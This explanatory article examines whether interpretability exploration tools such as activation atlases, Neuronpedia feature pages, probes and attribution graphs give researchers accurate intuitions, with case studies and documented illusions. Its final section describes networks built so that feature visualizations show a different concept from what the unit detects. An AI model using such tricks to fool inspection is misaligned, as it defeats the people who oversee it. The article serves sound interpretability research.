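# Do interactive exploration tools give researchers accurate intuitions about the insides of neural networks?

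## What do exploration tools show, and when is an intuition about a model accurate?

An exploration tool is an interactive display for inspecting the inside of a trained neural network. Training, rather than a programmer, sets the rules the network follows, by adjusting millions or billions of numbers until the network classifies images or continues text well. A person can't make sense of these numbers by reading them directly, so exploration tools turn them into pictures, lists of example texts, dials and diagrams that a person can browse. Researchers form hunches from these displays, such as that one part of the network detects dogs, another retrieves state capitals, or certain numbers track the age of the person typing. Some of these hunches are right, and working out how many requires a little vocabulary and a definition of "right".

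### Units, activations and features

A network is a stack of layers, each made up of units. A unit is one neuron or, in an image network, one channel (a neuron applied to every patch of the image). For a given input, each unit produces a number called its activation. Researchers also use the word for a layer's whole list of numbers. In InceptionV1, the image classifier explored in *Exploring Neural Networks with Activation Atlases* (2019), that list can contain 512 numbers for a single patch.

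Many units in a neural network are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several unrelated things, so there is often no tidy description of what a unit responds to. A toy layer with two units shows how this can happen in a network that works well. Suppose that texts about dogs produce the activations (3, 3), texts about bread (3, −3) and texts about contracts (−3, 3). Unit 1 is high for dogs and bread, and unit 2 is high for dogs and contracts. Neither unit stands for anything a person would name, but the layer still distinguishes the three subjects because each has its own direction: (1, 1) for dogs, (1, −1) for bread and (−1, 1) for contracts. Researchers call a direction a feature when they take it to stand for one property of the input. *Mapping LLMs with Sparse Autoencoders* (Hussein, Raval and colleagues, 2025) explains the superposition hypothesis, the idea that real networks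 encode features this way on a large scale because they need to represent more features than they have neurons.

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small second network trained to find such directions. In the notation of *SAEs Are Good for Steering* (Arad, Mueller and Belinkov, 2025), an encoder turns the activations x into feature strengths a = σ(W_enc x + b_enc), where σ sets negative values to zero. A decoder then rebuilds the activations as x̂ = W_dec a + b_dec, and the columns of W_dec are the feature directions. The SAE is trained to rebuild x closely while keeping few features active at once.

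For the toy layer, a good encoder would compute (x₁ + x₂)/2 for dogs, (x₁ − x₂)/2 for bread and (x₂ − x₁)/2 for contracts. Suppose a text is about a dog that steals a loaf, and the activations for dogs and bread add up to (6, 0). The encoder gets 3 for dogs, 3 for bread and −3 for contracts, which it sets to zero, and the decoder rebuilds 3 × (1, 1) + 3 × (1, −1) = (6, 0). Someone watching only unit 2 would have seen it drop to zero and concluded that the dog had gone. However, a contract to supply bread would come out at (0, 0), because the two properties cancel, and no SAE could recover them. Representing three properties with two numbers therefore works only while properties that cancel rarely occur together.

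### Four families of tool

An activation atlas is a grid of feature visualizations, which are images optimized to strongly activate a chosen unit or direction in a network. In an atlas, each direction is the average of many similar activations, and similar averages are placed close together. The atlas of one middle layer of InceptionV1 shows animal heads at the top left, then fur and backs further down, then legs and feet on various kinds of ground, then bare sand that gradually gives way to beaches and open water. Each cell is also labeled with the class it most supports. Users can select a class and fade out the cells that contribute little to it. For "fireboat", mostly windows, cranes and water remain visible in a slightly later layer. The atlas covers only what was in its sample of a million training images.

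Newer maps mostly plot SAE features. Hussein and colleagues map the 16,384 features of one SAE from Gemma Scope, Google DeepMind's public collection for its Gemma language models. Each feature is a labelled point that a user can search for or hover over, and a large share of the features concern programming. *Visual Exploration of Feature Relationships in Sparse Autoencoders with Curated Concepts* (2025) describes the SAE Semantic Explorer, which lets the user start from a list of concepts, circle a group of points and read the details.

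Neuron and feature browsers give each unit or feature its own page. The best known is Neuronpedia, an open-source site with a search over 50 million features and other directions. Other browsers serve narrower purposes. SAEfarer, presented in *Exploring Text Classification Models with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), ranks a text classifier's features so that users can relate them to the classifier's errors. *ConceptTracer* (Knauer, Beinrucker and Rodner, 2026) describes a dashboard for relating single neurons to concepts that the user chooses beforehand, such as diagnostic codes for hospital patients. The dashboard shows how strongly a neuron's activity is associated with a concept and what share of the neuron's associations that concept accounts for. By default, it hides neuron-concept pairs that fail a significance test.

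This section uses one Neuronpedia page as a running example, the page for a feature related to dogs. The page begins with five feature labels, which are short descriptions of what the feature responds to. One is "dog walking accessories", another is about dogs as pets, often after "your" or "my", and a third is about training dogs, particularly for tracking and scent work. According to Neuronpedia's guide *SAE Features*, language models wrote many of the site's labels after seeing a feature's top-activating examples, the passages from a dataset on which it is most active. These passages normally fill much of a feature page. The dog page also gives an activation density of 0.243%, which means the feature is active on roughly one token (a word or piece of a word) in 410.

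A list next to this shows the output words that the feature promotes, each with a score: " dog" at 1.73, " dogs" at 1.63, " canine" at 1.54, " puppy" at 1.43. Arad and colleagues explain that the usual method multiplies the feature's direction by the matrix that converts the model's final activations into word scores. This treats the feature as if it wrote straight to the output, with no layers in between, so the list isn't a record of what the model does when the feature is active.

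A feature page also has a test box, where the user can type any sentence and see where the feature is active. A "Steer" button leads to an intervention, which is a deliberate change to an input or an activation to see its effect. According to Neuronpedia's *Steering*, the default method multiplies the feature's direction by a strength that the user sets on a slider, then adds the result to the model's activations while the model writes. Neuronpedia then shows the ordinary and steered replies side by side.

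Probing dashboards start from a property instead of a unit. A probe is a simple classifier trained to predict a property from a network's activations. A linear probe computes Wh + b from the activations h (*A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations*, 2026). TalkTuner, a prototype from Fernanda Viégas and Martin Wattenberg's lab, shows a chatbot's internal estimates of its user's age, gender, race and income beside the conversation, with the chatbot's confidence and a slider for each, according to the Berkman Klein Center (2025). A more recent dashboard, described in *Surfacing Neural Activations Over Multi-Turn Conversation Improves User Calibration* (Karny, Baez and Pataranutaporn, 2026), shows six traits of the chatbot itself, including empathy, toxicity and sycophancy, in a sunburst chart that changes with every turn. Each reading measures how far the activation at the end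 of the user's message points along a direction for that trait, so it is available before the reply begins.

*LensLapse* (2026) is a similar tool, but it doesn't need a probe. For every layer and every position in a text, it shows the word the model would predict if its final step came right after that layer, and a slider shows how these predictions change during training. All these dashboards share a weakness that *Probing the "Conscious" Mind* (2026) points out: a concept can be readable in the middle of a network even if no later part of the network uses it.

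Attribution graph explorers let users examine attribution graphs, which are diagrams of estimated influences between features on the way from one input to one output. The current standard is Circuit Tracer, which came out of the AI company Anthropic's Fellows program, and Neuronpedia hosts it. The user types a prompt, gets a graph with many nodes and then simplifies it. The software's manual, *Attribution graphs and circuit tracing for language model interpretability*, lists clicking on a node, pinning it to a smaller graph, merging several nodes into a "supernode" and labeling it. Much of the final, readable picture is therefore the user's own work. Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) says only that the graphs "(partially) reveal" the steps behind an output.

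### When a hunch counts as accurate

An intuition about a network is accurate to the extent that it lets a person predict something they have not yet seen. A single display can suggest three different kinds of claim, and each kind supports different predictions.

*SUMMIT* (Hohman, Park and colleagues, 2019) presented an early tool that joined a map of activations to a graph of influences between channels. The tool showed that InceptionV1's recognition of the tench, a yellow-brown fish, draws on what looks like a detector for hands holding fish. Somebody who sees that display may come to believe three kinds of claim. An activation claim is about what makes a component active, for example that the detector will respond to new photographs of hands holding fish and not to other pictures. Researchers can test it with new images. An effect claim is about what the component does to the output, for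 example that silencing the detector will lower the score for "tench". Testing it requires an intervention on the network. A behaviour claim is about the model as a whole, for example that it will do worse on a tench that swims alone in a pond. Researchers can test that with a set of pond photographs, without looking inside the network.

Each of these can be true while the others are false. The detector might respond exactly as described, but silencing it might change little because other channels carry enough information about the fish. Or silencing it might lower the score somewhat without causing the classifier to get the lone tench wrong.

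Predictions should also be compared with a baseline. The dog feature is inactive on 99.757% of tokens, so someone who has never seen its page could answer "inactive" every time and almost always be right. An intuition deserves credit only for how much it improves on that baseline. A claim about when a feature activates is accurate only if the feature is active where predicted and inactive elsewhere. Top-activating examples mostly provide evidence about the first condition.

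The easiest mistake to make is to infer a feature's effect from what activates it, and Arad and colleagues give an example. A feature in layer 8 of one of Google's Gemma 2 models is active on the word "primary". The usual calculation from the weights shows that it also promotes "primary", in various spellings. The two panels on a feature page would therefore agree, and almost anyone would expect that turning the feature up makes the model write "primary". The researchers turned it up while the model continued the words "She saw a". At medium strength the model wrote an unremarkable sentence about a teacher, and at high strength it repeated "school" over and over. The feature seems to register that the word just read was "primary", which "school" tends to follow. Someone reading the feature page would have been right about what activates the feature but wrong about its effect, even though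 both panels supported the guess.

Conversely, a feature in layer 22 promotes "hair" and its variants, but none of the promoted words appear among the tokens that activate it most. Steering with it produced a fluent sentence about a girl whose hair was a mess. Arad and colleagues quantify the contrast with two scores. The input score is the share of a feature's top-activating tokens that are also among the 20 words it promotes, and the output score measures how much turning the feature up raises the probability of those words. The "primary" feature has an input score of 0.82 and an output score of 0.000005, while the "hair" feature has scores of 0 and 0.81.

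Readers can sometimes spot a mismatch between a feature's label and its effect on the output without running anything. One feature on Neuronpedia is labelled "documentation links and related topics", but "documentation" is among the words it makes less likely. The words it promotes most are "Introduction", "Concepts" and "Installation". The feature may be active at a link, with headings like these coming after it. Someone who reads only the label and uses the feature to steer the model towards documentation will probably be surprised. *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions* (2025) argues for basing labels on both examples of activating text and measurements of the output, since the two capture different information.

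### Feeling sure, and finding out

How well a person understands a network can differ from how well they feel they understand it. Karny and colleagues borrow a distinction from research on human–computer interaction. Functional mental models cover what a system does on the surface, while structural ones match its inner workings. A chat window alone supports only functional models. Exploration tools could support structural ones, but an explanation of inner workings can sound structural and still not help anyone predict what the network will do. The researchers therefore asked people to predict a chatbot's behaviour and rate their confidence in the prediction. People are well calibrated when their confidence matches their accuracy.

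Attractive displays make it easy to mistake a feature of the display for a feature of the network. On the activation atlas, a viewer can trace a smooth path from water over beach to rocky cliffs, but the network may not order landscapes this way. *Exploring Neural Networks with Activation Atlases* warns that such paths are identified after the fact on the flattened two-dimensional map, and that it is unknown how they run through the original space of activations.

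Browsing is a good way to find hypotheses, but testing them is a different activity, even when the same website offers both. Testing a hypothesis means writing down a prediction, choosing inputs other than the ones that suggested the hypothesis, and accepting beforehand that some result would count against it. This can take little work, as the dog feature shows. If "dog walking accessories" is the right label, the feature should be active on "The leash hung by the door" and inactive on "The wolfhound slept". If the feature responds to dogs in general, it should be active on the wolfhound sentence. Typing these two short sentences into the test box can distinguish the labels, but typing in ten more sentences about dogs on leads would not, because both labels predict activity on them.

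Neuronpedia has built the same step into its interface for Circuit Tracer. Lin (2025), in *Collaborating on Circuits, New Graph Features, and a Fellowship Opportunity*, starts from the prompt "The capital of the state containing Dallas is" and a graph that suggests a chain from Dallas to Texas, then to "capital", then to Austin. Suppressing the "capital" group of features made the model answer "Texas". Suppressing the "Texas" group made it answer "Albany", the capital of New York. We wouldn't expect the model to keep naming state capitals if the intervention had merely damaged it. Adding a California feature gave "Sacramento", which is stronger evidence because the hypothesis predicts that exact word. Lin calls this strong evidence without claiming proof, which seems fair for one prompt. The Dallas graph can't show whether the same "Texas" features play the same role when the city is Houston.

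## What correct discoveries have come from exploring by hand?

Researchers have confirmed a number of hunches from exploration tools with separate tests. One of the fullest records concerns the activation atlas, which Shan Carter of Google and four colleagues introduced in *Exploring Neural Networks with Activation Atlases*. Turning a million photographs into one map loses information, so how far to trust a hunch from an atlas depends partly on how its makers built it.

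### From a million photographs to one map

Carter and colleagues ran a million training photographs through InceptionV1 and kept the activations from one randomly chosen patch of each photograph, away from the edges. They used an algorithm called UMAP to place each of these lists of numbers as a point on a flat map, with similar lists close together where possible. They then laid a grid over the map, averaged the activations in each cell and drew a feature visualization of each average.

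To draw it, an optimizer adjusts an image until the image's activations h resemble the average v. The usual goal is a large dot product h·v, but an image can reach that with activations that are simply strong all round. The researchers therefore multiplied the dot product by a power of the cosine of the angle between h and v, and maximized

(h·v)ⁿ⁺¹ / (‖h‖ ‖v‖)ⁿ

This puts more weight on pointing the same way as v.

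The class name on each cell comes from a second calculation. For an activation h and a class c, the estimated contribution is h · ∇ₕ logit_c, where the gradient measures how fast the class's score rises as each unit's activation rises. Suppose h is (4, 1), and the score for "great white shark" rises by 0.5 when the first number increases by 1 and falls by 1 when the second number increases by 1. The contribution is then 4 × 0.5 − 1 × 1 = 1. The researchers averaged these contributions over each cell. In the last layer before the output, the relationship is linear, so the calculation is straightforward. Further back, it is a linear approximation, and in early layers the top classes are close to arbitrary.

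Several of these steps can mislead a viewer. An average may not resemble any of the activations that went into it. For example, equal numbers of the activations (6, 0) and (0, 6) average to (3, 3), a direction that no photograph in the cell produced. Carter and colleagues warn that a badly chosen grid size can hide important features in this way, and that other projection settings can give a different map. They also tried standard clustering algorithms, which would have kept each average close to activations that occur, but dropped them because the pictures looked worse and were harder to interpret. That choice is defensible for something people have to read, but it means that what the atlas shows depends partly on what was easy to interpret.

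An atlas also can't show how directions combine. Atlases of two layers put similar features in unrelated places. The researchers found it hard to learn anything from comparing atlases of two slightly different networks.

### Three hunches and a test with patches

A full atlas is too crowded to show how a network tells two similar classes apart, so Carter and colleagues drew a separate plot for a pair of classes. Each picture's horizontal position shows the difference between its contributions to the two classes, so pictures that strongly favour one class appear on the far left and those that strongly favour the other appear on the far right.

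In a comparison of "snorkel" and "scuba diver", the scuba side had shark-like creatures and something round, shiny and metallic that also contributed strongly to "steam locomotive". The researchers guessed that the network was using its locomotive detectors to recognize air tanks. In a comparison of "grey whale" and "great white shark", the shark side included what looked like a baseball. They guessed that one detector responds both to a baseball's red stitching and to a shark's white teeth and pink mouth. When "frying pan" was compared with "wok", noodles appeared on the wok side.

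Each guess can be tested with a photograph. If baseball stitching passes for shark teeth, then pasting a baseball into a picture of a grey whale should make the network classify it as "great white shark". A small baseball did that, while a larger one changed the label to "baseball". Pasting noodles into a picture of a frying pan was less effective at producing the label "wok". This may be because the noodle pictures lay nearer the middle of the plot, where the margin in favour of "wok" was smaller.

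The researchers then tried ten sample patches per set on 1,000 training photographs of the starting class. The patches switched the answer to the target class in about two in five cases. Choosing the best of the four corners and the most effective size for each photograph raised this to about one in two, though keeping the best of several tries improves any method's results. The researchers also compared each patch with a patch of random noise, to check that the patches didn't work merely by covering up the whale.

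This is good evidence for a claim about behaviour, because the patches changed the network's classification to the one the researchers had named, out of 1,000 possible classes. However, "great white shark" is an obvious second choice for something grey in the sea, and a noise patch doesn't control for the presence of some other real object. A patch showing an unrelated object, such as a teapot, would have been a stronger control. The researchers tested their guess about the mechanism less thoroughly, because they didn't switch off the supposed stitching-and-teeth detector to see whether the baseball lost its effect.

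Carter and colleagues tested only this network. They say that some pairs of classes yield no such patches and that some pictures in the plots have no effect when pasted. They also picked an earlier comparison, between fireboats and streetcars, by hand for brevity.

### Searching for patches automatically

The atlas's makers expected a different approach to find such patches more systematically. In *Robust Feature-Level Adversaries are Interpretability Tools*, Casper, Nadeau and colleagues (2021) built a partly automatic one. They started with a network that generates realistic images and adjusted its internal values until the patch it produced, when pasted into photographs of bees, made the classifier ResNet50 label them "fly". Several of these patches contained colourful circles, which reminded a person looking at them of traffic lights. Pasting a photograph of a traffic light next to a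 bee changed the classifier's output from 55% confidence in "bee" to 97% confidence in "fly".

A person still has to interpret what the computer finds, but the search has the advantage of taking the starting class into account. When Casper and colleagues tried to get Indian elephants classified as African ones, they got no useful ideas from a method modelled on the atlas, presumably because the two classes share so many features. That was a single comparison, run by the makers of the rival method, and for each attack they show only the six photographs out of 50 on which it worked best. Neither project measured how many good patches a person finds per hour with each method, which a researcher choosing between them would want to know.

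### Curve detectors

In mid-2018, Chris Olah, who co-wrote the atlas, noticed a family of units in InceptionV1 that each responded to curves at a different angle. In *Curve Detectors* (2020), Cammarata, Goh and colleagues tested this on ten units in one early layer. The work took months, though they had expected it to take a week.

Much of the testing was done on a single unit. Nick Cammarata sorted more than 800 images by hand, without seeing how active the unit was on each, into curves, imperfect curves, curves facing another way and images with no curve. His labels matched the unit's activation well. Many of the top-activating examples are clocks, so browsing those alone could have suggested that the unit detects clocks. To rule this out, the researchers traced which units in the layer below had driven the activation and made a feature visualization of them, which showed the curves.

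The evidence is weaker at low activations. The unit is active in only 11% of cases, usually weakly, and most images that count as curves seem to activate it barely or not at all. The researchers attribute this partly to labelling errors and to how rare clear curves are. When they weighted each level of activation by how much it adds to the unit's average output, curves and imperfect curves made up 55% of the weighted total. It is therefore much safer to infer a curve from strong activation than to infer activation from the presence of a curve.

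Photographs aren't labelled with the angles and radii of the curves in them, so the researchers also drew their own curves. Some of these simple drawings raised the unit's activation to 24 standard deviations above its average. Colour hardly affected the activation. Angles were the sharpest test, because a unit that only detected lines in roughly the right direction should respond to them as strongly as to curves. The unit did respond to angles, but its response grew as the researchers rounded off the corner. Barely visible changes to a drawing could also shift the activation by several standard deviations, so even a correct description of the unit isn't enough to predict its exact activation.

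*Curve Circuits* (2021), by much the same group, provided a stronger test. The researchers worked out from the network's weights how it builds curve detectors from simpler units, then wrote the weights of a small network by hand to do the same thing. The handmade units responded to drawn curves approximately as the original ones do, across a range of radii and orientations. That match would be unlikely if the researchers had badly misunderstood the mechanism.

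The ten units were originally described as covering all orientations between them, but measurements showed gaps, which the researchers attributed partly to other units that respond to two orientations at once. *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (2024) applied sparse autoencoders to the same network and found additional curve detectors that fill gaps and aren't apparent in single units. People who browse a network unit by unit can therefore describe every unit they look at correctly and still miss members of the family.

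### The sentiment neuron

Researchers found the sentiment neuron by examining a classifier's weights, not by paging through units. Radford, Jozefowicz and Sutskever (2017), in *Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment*, trained a language model with 4,096 units on 82 million Amazon reviews. They then trained a simple classifier to tell good reviews from bad using the values of those units, with a penalty that favored using few of them. OpenAI's *Unsupervised sentiment neuron* reports that the classifier used surprisingly few, and that a closer look at its weights revealed one highly predictive unit.

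The researchers only then made the kind of display that an exploration tool offers. They coloured film reviews, character by character, according to the unit's value, and the colour changed as the reviewer moved from praise to complaint. A threshold on this one unit classified 92.30% of IMDB test reviews correctly, compared with 92.88% for a classifier that used all 4,096 units. Radford and colleagues took the small difference to suggest that the unit held almost all of the model's information about sentiment.

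Donnelly and Roegiest (2019), in *On Interpretability and Feature Representations*, tested that inference by training classifiers on all the units, on the sentiment neuron alone, and on all the other units without it. They measured each classifier's percentage accuracy on four sets of reviews.

| Units available to the classifier | Stanford Sentiment Treebank | Rotten Tomatoes | Customer reviews | IMDB |
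|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 91.76 | 87.52 | 91.38 | 92.28 |
| Sentiment neuron only | 88.52 | 84.52 | 88.33 | 91.46 |
| All except the sentiment neuron | 91.87 | 86.96 | 90.72 | 91.77 |

Removing the unit lowered accuracy by at most 0.66 percentage points, and on the Stanford set accuracy rose slightly. Donnelly and Roegiest also trained 1,000 classifiers on 100 randomly chosen units each, and most of them beat the sentiment neuron on the Stanford set. The comparison is uneven because it sets 100 units against one, but it does show that other units carry plenty of information about sentiment. The original hunch that this unit tracks sentiment still holds, but it was a mistake to conclude from how well the unit does alone that the others had little to add.

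Radford and colleagues also tested whether the unit affects what the model writes. When they held it at 1 during generation, the reviews were mostly favourable, and at −1 they were mostly unfavourable. Their evidence is a page of random samples without a count, and one of the "negative" reviews opens with "Great little item." Donnelly and Roegiest's ablation doesn't test this claim, because they removed the unit from the classifier's inputs and left the language model unchanged.

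### Planning a rhyme

The most recent of these cases comes from *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025), which used attribution graphs to study how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku completes a rhyming couplet. Given a first line about a man who saw a carrot and "had to grab it", the model wrote "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". The graph showed that features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line. The researchers had instead expected the model to improvise, choosing a rhyme only when it reached the end of the line.

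This suggested a plan, and a plan should be possible to change. The researchers suppressed the "rabbit" features at the line break, and the model became more likely to end on "habit". It also changed the words leading up to the rhyme, and wrote "His hunger was a powerful habit". When they suppressed both candidates and added a feature for "green", the chance of ending on "green" rose only if they did this at the line break. The same change at any other position had no effect. In a random sample of 25 poems, adding "rabbit" or "green" made the model end the line with the added word 70% of the time. (One of the printed successes for "rabbit" actually ends in "hare".)

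The suppression results matter more here than the 70%, because adding a feature shows that the model will follow a plan it is given, while suppressing one shows that it was relying on its own plan. The researchers also chose their labels and groupings before measuring the effects of interventions, which made it harder to fit their explanation to the results. They found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined, so either their tool missed the features in the rest or the model doesn't always plan.

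Other groups have since looked for the same mechanism in open-weight models, and whether they find it depends on the model and on what counts as planning. In *What's the plan?*, Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026) tested 23 models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. They computed the average difference in activations between first lines ending in, say, "-ing" and those ending in "-ight", and added it at one position near the end of the first line. This changed the rhyme in most models, so Maar and colleagues call such planning universal.

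However, changing the activations worked consistently only at the last word of the first line, where it is a lot like changing the word itself. Better evidence comes from second lines that the model had written to fit a rhyme. The researchers removed the last word, hid the first line and asked the model to fill the gap. Every model returned to the intended rhyme more often than chance, so the earlier words must have been leading towards it.

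Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, set a stricter standard for planning, requiring that a representation of the planned word cause both that word and the wording that prepares for it. They found that Qwen-3 models often identify a rhyme ahead of time but seldom plan far ahead.

In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui (2026) re-examined the activations at the line break. In the largest models of three families, a probe could predict the coming rhyme from these activations. Ma and Rui then replaced them with activations from a couplet with a different rhyme. In Gemma-3-27B, this switched the rhyme in up to 63% of completions (95% interval 48% to 78%, from only five pairs of prompts). It had almost no effect in every other model they tested, and those models kept relying on the rhyme word itself.

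A replication can also look more exact than it is. Jacopin (2026), in *What Is the Minimum Architecture for Prolepsis?*, repeated the position test on two small models and got a chart with the same shape as the original. In one example, the probability of the added word "around" was about 0.00000005 at every position except one, where it jumped to 0.457. But this position was the last token before the model wrote its answer, and Jacopin reported in a note added in July 2026 that the line break has no causal effect in these models. The original chart shows a decision made a whole line in advance, while Jacopin's shows a change made just before the model produces the rhyme.

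### What the successes share, and what went uncounted

In all four cases, researchers turned a picture into a prediction that could easily have failed. For example, they predicted that adding a baseball to a photograph would make the network label it a shark, and that rounding off a corner would raise the activation. They tested these predictions on material other than what had suggested them, such as new photographs, drawn shapes or changed activations. Each test dealt with only a handful of units or one line of verse, so the researchers didn't need to understand the whole network.

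Later corrections left each central observation intact but narrowed a claim about its extent. The sentiment neuron does track sentiment, but it doesn't hold almost all of the information about it. The curve units detect curves but don't cover every angle. Claude 3.5 Haiku plans some rhymes at the line break, but most of the open models tested for this don't. A display shows what is present where a researcher looks, but it gives much less information about the rest of the network or about other networks.

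Shan Carter and Chris Olah co-authored the atlas, the curve study and the rhyme study. These successes show what a few very experienced researchers can do with tools they helped build, often with months to spend on a single question. A newcomer who has only an afternoon to explore may do much worse.

The successes also don't show how often a hunch is right, because hardly anyone publishes the failures. InceptionV1's 1,000 classes form 499,500 pairs, and the atlas article describes patches for three of them without reporting how many other pairs were examined. If a researcher follows up 20 hunches, confirms four and writes about only those four, readers see no failures even though only one hunch in five was right.

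Lindsey and colleagues estimate, with unusual candor, that their graphs provided satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. This figure measures how often the researchers felt they had learned something, not how often their hunches were correct. A satisfying graph may still be wrong, since attribution graphs can contain errors.

A controlled study could measure how often people who have seen the atlas correctly predict which patches will change the network's answer, compared with people who have seen only sample photographs. No such study appears to exist. The closest experiments use displays of single units. In one of them, *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?* (2021), participants who saw feature visualizations did only slightly better than those who saw no images.

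## How have neuron viewers misled their users?

A neuron viewer usually shows a unit's top-activating examples or its feature visualization first. These inputs are striking but rare. The top ten sentences out of 200,000 are 0.005% of the dataset, all from one end of the unit's range. Anyone who describes the unit from those ten is guessing about the other 199,990 and about every kind of text the dataset leaves out, and in several documented cases the guess was wrong.

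### Neuron 221

The best-known case involves BERT, a language model made by Google. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) studied whether its single neurons have meanings that a person can name. They gave BERT 624,712 sentences from four datasets: questions from the website Quora, Wikipedia passages from a question-answering dataset, a random sample of Wikipedia, and sentences from online novels. For each sentence, they recorded the 768 numbers that BERT's last layer produces at the marker opening the input, which researchers often use as a summary of the whole sentence. Each number is one neuron's activation, so sorting the sentences by that number gives the neuron's top-activating examples.

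Neuron 221 was most active on different kinds of sentences in different datasets, even though the model was the same. Among the Quora questions, they asked what a song means, such as one by Eric Clapton or Tears for Fears. In the question-answering passages, they began with a date and then described an event, such as an RAF pilot ramming a German bomber in September 1940. In the novels, they described characters taking things out: a document from a briefcase, a business card from a pocket, a walkie-talkie from a coat. Someone who looked only at the Quora questions could have taken it for a neuron for song titles, or perhaps for a particular way of phrasing a question, and neither description would have fit the question-answering passages.

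To find out whether neuron 221 was a fluke, the researchers built a page that showed ten sentences at a time. These were the top examples for a random neuron, the top examples for a random direction in activation space, or sentences picked at random. Two annotators looked for a property that the sentences in each set shared, which could be as simple as length. They knew which dataset the sentences came from, but not how the page had chosen them.

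| How the page chose the ten sentences | Both annotators found a pattern | Neither did | They disagreed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top examples for a neuron | 20 of 25 (80%) | 3 (12%) | 2 (8%) |
| Top examples for a random direction | 27 of 33 (82%) | 0 | 6 (18%) |
| At random | 4 of 29 (14%) | 14 (48%) | 11 (38%) |

The two annotators rarely both found a pattern in random sentences, so they weren't merely imagining the patterns in the top examples. But the top examples for random directions showed patterns as often as those for neurons. Since almost any direction has such a pattern, finding one in a neuron's top examples is poor evidence that the neuron is a meaningful part of the network.

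The themes also changed from one dataset to another. The researchers counted an average of 2.5 distinct patterns per neuron across the four datasets. This average may be based on few neurons, because the annotated sets for neurons total only 25.

Bolukbasi and colleagues ran a larger test without annotators, using 915 words that occur at least 100 times in every dataset. They sorted each dataset's sentences into five equal groups by a neuron's activation and checked whether a word became steadily more common, or steadily rarer, from one group to the next. Five numbers in random order rise or fall steadily 1.7% of the time (2 of 5! = 120 orderings). In any single dataset, between 23% and 30% of neuron-word pairs showed a steady trend, but only 1.9% did so in all four datasets.

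Chance does not explain that last figure, because steady trends in four datasets at once would occur by luck less than once in ten million tries. Some neurons do track something across all four datasets. However, the words with the most such trends include "can", "is" and "was", which a user would be unlikely to guess from a list of questions about songs.

### Why the patterns did not carry over

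Part of the explanation is that each dataset occupies its own region of BERT's activation space. The regions are distinct enough that a simple classifier can usually identify a sentence's dataset from its activations. Sentences that lie close together in this space also tend to resemble each other.

In a toy version of this, two numbers represent each sentence, and the neuron's activation is the first. Suppose that Quora questions about songs lie near (5, 8) and questions about jobs near (1, 8), while Wikipedia sentences about dated events lie near (5, −8) and descriptions of towns near (1, −8). Sorting each dataset by the first number puts songs at the top of the Quora list and dated events at the top of the Wikipedia list. Both groups have an activation of about 5, although their second numbers differ by about 16. The pattern is convincing because the neuron does separate the two groups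 within each dataset, but "songs" is the wrong description of the neuron across the whole space.

The evidence that close neighbours produce the patterns is weaker than the evidence that the datasets are separate. The researchers measured how much a neuron's top examples resemble a cluster of nearest neighbours, on a scale from 0 to 1. Sets of top examples with a pattern scored 0.026, and sets without one scored 0.010. The difference is statistically clear overall but not within every dataset, and both scores are low.

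They also considered whether a few odd sentences caused the illusion, since the 1% of Quora questions farthest from the rest took 48% of the places among the top examples. The illusion persisted after they removed those questions, and even after they removed the farthest 10%. The annotators may have read some of the patterns into the sentences, because one annotator found 23 patterns in 40 sets while another found 40 in 25.

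All of this concerns one model and mostly its last layer, though an informal look at two earlier layers suggested the same problem.

### A unit for static whose best image is a grey square

Optimized images can be even less typical than top-activating examples. In a 2017 blog post, *Gaussian Distributions are Soap Bubbles*, Ferenc Huszár described a hypothetical unit that responds perfectly to images of random static. The image that activates it most might be a plain grey square.

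The mathematics is short. Take images of 100 × 100 pixels and write each one as a list x of 10,000 numbers, which give each pixel's difference from mid-grey. In static, every number comes independently from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. The probability density of an image is then proportional to exp(−‖x‖²/2), where ‖x‖² is the sum of the 10,000 squared numbers. Suppose that the unit's activation rises and falls with this density, for example

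a(x) = 6,000 − ‖x‖²/2,

with negative values set to zero. The activation is highest when every number in x is 0, and that image is the grey square.

Static looks nothing like the grey square, but it also activates the unit. The square of each number in a static image averages 1, so ‖x‖² is about 10,000, give or take 141, and the length ‖x‖ is about 100. The unit's activation is therefore close to 1,000 for almost every image of static, compared with 6,000 for the grey square. A high-contrast photograph with a ‖x‖² of 20,000 does not activate the unit.

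The grey square has the highest density of any image, but there are far more images at a distance of 100 from it than close to it. The volume at distance r grows as r⁹⁹⁹⁹, so the probability of an image being at that distance is proportional to r⁹⁹⁹⁹ · exp(−r²/2), which peaks at r = √9,999, almost exactly 100.

Different units can also share the same best image. If neighbouring pixels tend to match, static looks like soft blotches instead of fine grain. The probability density of a blotchy image x is proportional to exp(−xᵀΣ⁻¹x/2), where Σ describes how the pixels vary together, and it too is highest at x = 0. A unit for grain and a unit for blotches would then have the same feature visualization, so nobody could tell them apart by looking at it.

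This is a thought experiment, and it depends on the activation following the density. A unit that computed 100 − (‖x‖ − 100)² instead would be active on static and inactive on the grey square. Huszár's unit could also be called a detector of greyness, because it responds to grey most of all, but a person who had seen only the image that activates it most would be unlikely to predict that it responds to static. Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Towards falsifiable interpretability research*, use the example to warn against assuming that a visualization represents a neuron's behaviour.

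### Networks altered to show the wrong picture

Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023), in *Don't trust your eyes*, built working networks with misleading visualizations. In one of them, they started with two units in the last layer of InceptionV1. Unit F responds to feathers and unit D to doughnuts. They added a small classifier E that outputs 1 for a natural photograph and 0 for an image undergoing optimization. The two are easy to distinguish because optimization starts from random noise and never arrives at anything like a photograph. Three further units combine these signals:

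B = ReLU(D − kE)

C = ReLU(F − k(1 − E))

A = B + C

Here ReLU sets negative values to 0, and k is a very large number. For a photograph, E is 1, so B is 0 and A equals F. While a feature visualization is being optimized, E is 0, so C is 0 and A equals D. So unit A responds to feathers in photographs, but its feature visualization shows a doughnut.

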